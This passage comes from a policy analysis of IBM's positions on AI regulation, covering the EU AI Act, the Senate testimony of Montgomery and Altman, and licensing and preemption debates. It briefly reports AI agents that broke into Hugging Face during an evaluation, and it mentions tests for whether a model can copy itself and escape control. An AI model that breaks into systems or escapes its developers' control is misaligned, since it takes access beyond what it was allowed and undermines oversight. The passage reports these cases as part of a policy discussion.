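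These duties apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model, so Chapter V is the Act's clearest departure from precision regulation. It also conflicts with much of what IBM sought in its clause on suppliers, which listed pre-trained models alongside ordinary software tools.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, accuses large technology firms of working to shift duties from themselves to deployers. IBM's 2021 clause would have had that effect. IBM responds that risk depends on how a system is used, which the customer decides.

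This answer works well for Watson Studio, where customers bring the data and train the model. It is much weaker for a pre-trained model, because the customer inherits any biases and errors the developer left in it. IBM's 2020 framework would assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, which for these defects is often the developer.

The submission is also somewhat inconsistent. IBM described a market in which one company may build a whole system or a customer may assemble it from several vendors' parts, and in which either the original developer or a later user might be the right one to test for bias. If so, the law should assign responsibility according to who did what in each case, but IBM asked for a rule that would exempt suppliers as a class.

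Later researchers agree with IBM about the complexity. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes AI supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles allow. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) distinguishes four kinds of company: those that provide a foundation model, those that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into a product and those that deploy the result. One company may do several of these things, and the Act's two main roles do not neatly match these activities.

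To see how the duties now divide, suppose a software company adapts an IBM language model to score loan applicants and sells the system to a bank.

1. The software house is the provider in the EU sense of a high-risk system. It must manage the risks, check the data, write the documentation and show that the system complies before selling it.
2. The bank is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and assess its effects on applicants' fundamental rights before using it.
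3. IBM is the provider in the EU sense of the general-purpose model, with the duties in Chapter V. It is also a supplier to the software house, and the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help IBM will give.

Under IBM's 2021 clause, only the first two companies would have had binding duties.

Article 25(4) requires the written agreement, and the 2026 amendments added AI models by name to the products it covers. Suppliers that release tools publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. IBM therefore could not avoid the duty by publishing its model openly.

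Under a separate rule, a customer that gives a finished, low-risk AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider in the EU sense. The original seller must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow technical access for testing. The seller can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company in IBM's position could put such a term in its standard contracts, but it would lose customers who want the system for high-risk uses.

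Breaches of both rules can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", but the Act's definition of an operator does not mention companies that supply only tools or components, so it is uncertain whether they can be fined. If they can't, a customer may have a contract with its supplier but no regulator to help enforce it.

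The same amendments moved the law slightly further from judging systems by their intended use. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and it also covers other systems if they can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and the company has not installed adequate safeguards, so a company can break the law with an image generator it meant for harmless work.

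### The AI Pact and the Code of Practice

One of IBM's two voluntary commitments linked to the Act was to join the AI Pact, a Commission scheme that encourages companies to prepare before the law requires it. The first companies signed in September 2024, and the European Commission says more than 230 have now done so. SCL's *Companies sign EU AI Pact to drive trustworthy and safe AI development* lists three core pledges: adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and teach staff about AI. These were not demanding for IBM, which already had an ethics board.

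The second commitment matters more. In August 2025 IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Kroet, 2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and describes practical ways to meet the duties in Chapter V of the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so a company with no such models has little to do under it.

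By signing the Code, a company signals that it intends to follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. IBM has to meet its legal duties whether or not it signs.

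This arrangement resembles the reward for voluntary standards that IBM proposed in 2020, but it is weaker. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards can do, and it does not protect a company from claims by people its models harm. IBM signed anyway, which is better evidence that it is willing to accept Chapter V than its general statements in favour of regulation, although refusing would have brought closer scrutiny without removing any duty.

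### The delay

After losing on general-purpose models, IBM asked for help complying with the Act as it stood rather than for its repeal. In September 2024, a month after the law entered into force, *IBM unveils new Digital Policy Agenda for EU policymakers* (Leclerc, 2024) listed making "trusted AI a reality in Europe" first among six goals and asked for active support for companies' compliance efforts. Chanthadavong quoted Leclerc as saying that "the focus should be on ensuring it works in practice". That position leaves room for simplifying the rules. IBM also works through trade associations, including the software industry group BSA, which interviewed Leclerc on risk-based regulation in *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM's Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024).

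IBM's 2021 warning about timing has largely proved correct. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

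The European Union cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities when it postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. IBM had foreseen the bottleneck, which does not mean it caused the delay. But its insistence on putting harmonised standards first made the timetable depend on the standards bodies, which then ran late. Commission specifications might have filled the gap sooner, but the companies that help write the standards would have had less influence.

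The postponement also changes who must comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the seller can keep supplying new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system first sold in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's high-risk duties applying, while a competing product launched a month later would have to meet all of them.

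## Foundation models and IBM's case against licensing

IBM's 2020 framework rates a system by its intended use, but the developer of a foundation model often has no particular use in mind. Christina Montgomery, the AI ethics researcher Francesca Rossi and Joshua New of the Policy Lab addressed this problem in *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models*, a white paper from spring 2023. They accept that such models can do harm in new ways, for example by "hallucinating" (producing plausible falsehoods), but they want lawmakers to keep regulating by risk and context and to concentrate on deployers, according to IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*.

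Under this approach, the law would rate each use of a model rather than the model itself. A bank that used a language model to score loan applicants would have to meet the rules for credit decisions, while a restaurant that used the same model to answer questions about its menu would have to do little more than tell customers that they were talking to a machine.

Montgomery, Rossi and New ask lawmakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks carefully. The call for flexibility continues IBM's earlier preference for standards and guidance, which officials can revise faster than a statute. The request about business models matters more to IBM commercially, because the company sells AI mainly to other businesses and wants the law to treat those products differently from chatbots that anyone can use.

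The request for transparency is less consistent with a focus on deployers. Montgomery told the US Senate that developers should have to disclose technical information about a model's development, performance and training data. That duty would apply whatever the customer did with the model. Deployers do need the information. IBM researchers Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that companies acquiring a model often don't learn how its developer built it or tested it for risks.

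### Montgomery and Altman at the Senate

Montgomery testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the scientist Gary Marcus. In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes differ, but neither set is mainly about wrenches. She thought regulating generative AI apart from its applications would be a "serious error."

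Her requests were firmer than those of 2020. She wanted clear guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, a judgement the earlier framework had left to companies. For those uses, she wanted the law to require impact assessments that include tests for bias.

Altman proposed regulating the models themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). A new agency would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Developers would have to run safety tests, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape their control, and independent experts would audit compliance. Altman thought computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, but he preferred to look at capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted licences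 more for future systems than for those of 2023, and lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects with less capable models.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked all three witnesses whether they wanted such an agency. Altman and Marcus did, but Montgomery answered "I don't think so" and argued for building on existing regulators. When Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, she replied "some of them, potentially, yes", but he interrupted before she could say which. Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency, and she said "Oh, absolutely." Her two answers about an agency are compatible if she meant that existing regulators should act first and a new agency might follow. She was still more open to licensing than IBM was in its later statements.

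Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that regulating uses of AI would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She ran out of time before Montgomery could respond. The objection is serious for a general chatbot, since its deployer may offer it for harmless purposes while users choose harmful ones.

Montgomery's position on lawsuits is also unclear. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care she favoured was consistent with a private right of action, which would let injured people sue. She replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, in her written *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked for enforcement by regulators "rather than through a private right of action". She also saw no need for a new liability framework, since courts could apply existing common law to most cases. She may have meant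 to endorse only the duty of care at the hearing, but a senator could reasonably have thought she also supported a private right of action.

The witnesses also differed on how dangerous AI might become. Altman warned that the technology could "go quite wrong", and Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Montgomery's statement deals with bias, misinformation and misuse and does not mention human extinction. She opposed an open letter's demand for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, writing that "these systems are within our control today". She was judging the systems of 2023, so her argument does little to answer people worried about later ones.

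### Krishna's case against licences

By August 2023 IBM was stating its opposition more plainly, with Krishna saying that neither pausing nor licensing AI would be effective, according to Business Insider India (2023). In September he joined the heads of Meta, Google, Amazon and X at the AI Insight Forum, a private meeting where technology executives and others advised senators.

In an article setting out IBM's recommendations, Krishna argued that governments should regulate high-risk uses of AI and leave algorithms alone, as he thought they had done with semiconductors: "we have never licensed the invention of new chips". He wanted both developers and deployers to be liable, without the kind of broad immunity that Section 230 gives internet platforms. He opposed a licensing regime because he said it would raise costs, disadvantage smaller companies and open-source developers, and entrench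 the market power of a few large companies. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it.

Krishna went further on liability than the Policymaker's Guide, which focused on deployers. In POLITICO's *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* (2023), he argued that companies take more responsibility for their products when the law makes them liable for harm. He admitted that IBM would face legal risk too, but expected its corporate customers to have a financial interest in obeying the law. He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce this accountability, which matters because Montgomery had just advised them against a private right of action.

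Microsoft, unlike IBM, supported licensing. Its president, Brad Smith, called licences "indispensable" in high-risk situations and compared them to driving licences, according to Quartz (2023). Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley were proposing a licensing regime at the time.

Krishna's argument about incumbents is strongest against a licence for all AI development. Altman had proposed a licence for only the most capable models, and the few companies that can afford to train those could probably afford to comply. But a threshold does not remove the problem entirely, because a fixed one would eventually catch smaller developers as training gets cheaper, and a regulator might not raise it. Open developers would also be unable to meet some conditions. A company can monitor users and cut them off if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the model's weights, the learned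 numbers that determine its behaviour.

### The AI Alliance and IBM's interest in open models

IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI. More than 50 organisations joined at the start, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and several universities. They planned to work on shared safety tests, open models and advice to policymakers. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were not founding members.

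The alliance argues that open models increase scrutiny and competition. Outside researchers can download and examine them, and small companies can adapt them without paying a larger rival for access. Krishna also argues that open development involves more people in making AI and improves security.

IBM has a business reason to agree. It publishes its Granite language models openly and sells software, computing and consulting to companies that use such models. It also owns Red Hat, which makes its money from supporting open-source software. IBM's *Responsible use guide* for Granite quotes David Cox, who leads the company's work on AI models, as saying that "open innovation is the story of human progress."

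The kind of licence Altman proposed would probably not have covered IBM's own models, which were much smaller than OpenAI's. The greater risk to IBM was that other companies would stop releasing powerful models that IBM's customers could use. OpenAI also had an interest, because it sold access to closed models and a licence could have kept out competitors with open ones. These motives make it unwise to rely on either company's claims about who would benefit, though they don't settle the argument over licensing.

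### Capabilities that exist before any use

Rules for uses work only if little can go wrong before someone chooses a use, which is doubtful for the most capable models. A model trained to write software may also learn to break into computers, even if nobody intends to sell it for that purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation that involved no customer or end use. A law that applied only to deployers would not cover a developer's internal tests.

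Publishing a model's weights adds another difficulty, because anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass the result on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A criminal who downloads the model will ignore any requirement to carry out an impact assessment. Liability may not help much either, because the culprit may be impossible to find and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what any company can pay.

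IBM's own publications support part of this objection. *Foundation models* (2024), a catalogue from the company's AI Ethics Board, describes some risks as "intrinsic to foundation models" and lists attacks that break through a model's guardrails. It also warns that correcting problems after training and deployment may not be enough to guarantee proper behaviour. Piorkowski and his colleagues hold that risks such as hallucination and toxic output remain when a model is put to a different use.

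Krishna's comparison with chips is weaker than it looks, because the United States can require a licence to export the most powerful AI chips based on their performance. IBM itself had asked in 2020 for export controls on one-to-many facial recognition. It evidently thought requiring government permission was appropriate when a technology was especially open to abuse and the buyer was a foreign government.

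Piorkowski and colleagues answer part of the objection by pointing out that a model's tendency to produce false summaries may matter little for a film review and a great deal for a legal contract. An official who tests only the model cannot know which case applies. This argument is persuasive for ordinary errors and biases, but much less so for detailed help with a biological weapon, which would be dangerous in almost any public product.

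Jacobino, in *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, reports that Krishna has also argued that regulating the technology would drive it offshore. A national licence can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a model, and it would deprive domestic users of the benefits of open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, found that people on different sides of the debate increasingly accept open release as a positive and lasting part of AI, despite its risks and limits. That is a reason to avoid a general ban on open models, though it does not show that every model is safe to release.

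The best reply is that governments don't need licensing to act before a model is in use. They can demand tests, disclosure and security measures, and make developers liable for negligence. Krishna has moved in this direction. In the interview with Jacobino, he wanted developers to answer for "what the models can do", a standard based on capability as much as use.

He went further in an interview that appeared by June 2026, when the US government was examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. He said in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that reviews taking a few days or weeks would serve everybody well, but a "bloated bureaucracy" would not. He did not say whether officials should be able to block a model that failed, a power that would in effect make the review a licence.

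IBM's case is therefore convincing against licensing AI in general, but not against compulsory testing of the most capable models before release. Testing open models before release is crucial because a danger found afterward may be impossible to remove.

### What IBM accepted voluntarily

IBM had already promised to do some of this testing. In September 2023 it and seven other companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which OpenAI, Google, Meta and four others had accepted in July. The companies agreed to test models before release, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also agreed to protect unreleased weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and report what their models can and cannot do. These promises carried no penalties, and most of them concerned the model rather than a particular use of it.

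In February 2024 IBM joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations that advised the government on testing and standards. Membership let IBM help shape the standards but did not require it to withhold any model from release.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which IBM and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would define risks too severe to tolerate and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this. On paper, IBM accepted that a model could be too dangerous to build, whatever its intended use.

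It is doubtful that IBM fully kept this promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with published frameworks, but not IBM. METR may have left out more general AI governance documents, of which IBM has several. The Ethics Board's catalogue of risks can't count as the promised framework, because it came out three months before the Seoul summit. In a later review of the board's work, IBM mentions the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate and broader statement, among commitments it calls "voluntary but non-binding".

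### IBM and American law

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models, as measured by the computing power used to train them, to report their safety test results to the government. This had previously been a voluntary promise. Krishna supported the requirement, though he expected any AI regulation to be imperfect, according to CryptoRank. The requirement was an exception to precision regulation because it depended on a model's size and applied before anyone used the model. IBM's models were probably too small to be covered. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

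Deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of real people, suited IBM's precision regulation approach better. In December 2023, IBM welcomed the Senate's draft NO FAKES Act, which would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. In early 2024, it asked lawmakers to protect elections, creators and privacy from deepfakes. Its proposals included a ban on distributing materially deceptive election deepfakes and liability for people who share intimate images without consent.

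These rules target a specific harm and the person who causes it, without regulating the underlying model. They would work well against a known campaign or company but poorly against an anonymous user abroad. The EU's 2026 ban on AI systems that produce such intimate images addresses this gap by also requiring safeguards from the companies that make the systems.

IBM has also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. In her June 2023 answers to the Senate, Montgomery listed this among the elements of precision regulation, along with disclosure rules and impact assessments for high-risk systems. A single national standard would spare companies from complying with many different laws, but it would protect the public only if Congress wrote it.

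Krishna later seemed willing to accept a federal override of state AI laws without new federal rules. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), he regretted the failure of Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to halt state regulation of AI. He said IBM wanted federal legislation, but when Axios asked what it should contain, he named no new rule and pointed to existing laws on fraud and consumer protection. According to the Daily Tribune (2025), an IBM official had urged policymakers six months earlier to "enact smart regulation now" and repeated the three recommendations of 2023.

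IBM took a similar tone in India. Sandip Patel, who runs its business there, praised the country for regulating AI without stifling innovation or investment, in IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). In the same interview, he promoted IBM's governance software and said the Indian company Infosys had dropped its own version to adopt it. IBM can evidently sell such software where regulation is light, so it depends less on strict laws than one might expect from its products.

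In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

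Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The technology industry had lost fights over the override in the Senate and Connecticut, and lawmakers were considering a federal "floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor normally sets a minimum that states may exceed, so it would not give IBM the uniform rules it asked for in 2023.

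IBM is not known to have endorsed or opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, and its April 2026 lobbying form lists no AI bill. The draft would give IBM the federal override it has long wanted. The draft's audits conflict with IBM's principle of regulating uses, because they would apply to developers of powerful models regardless of how customers use them. However, IBM is not among the four companies that would face the audits.
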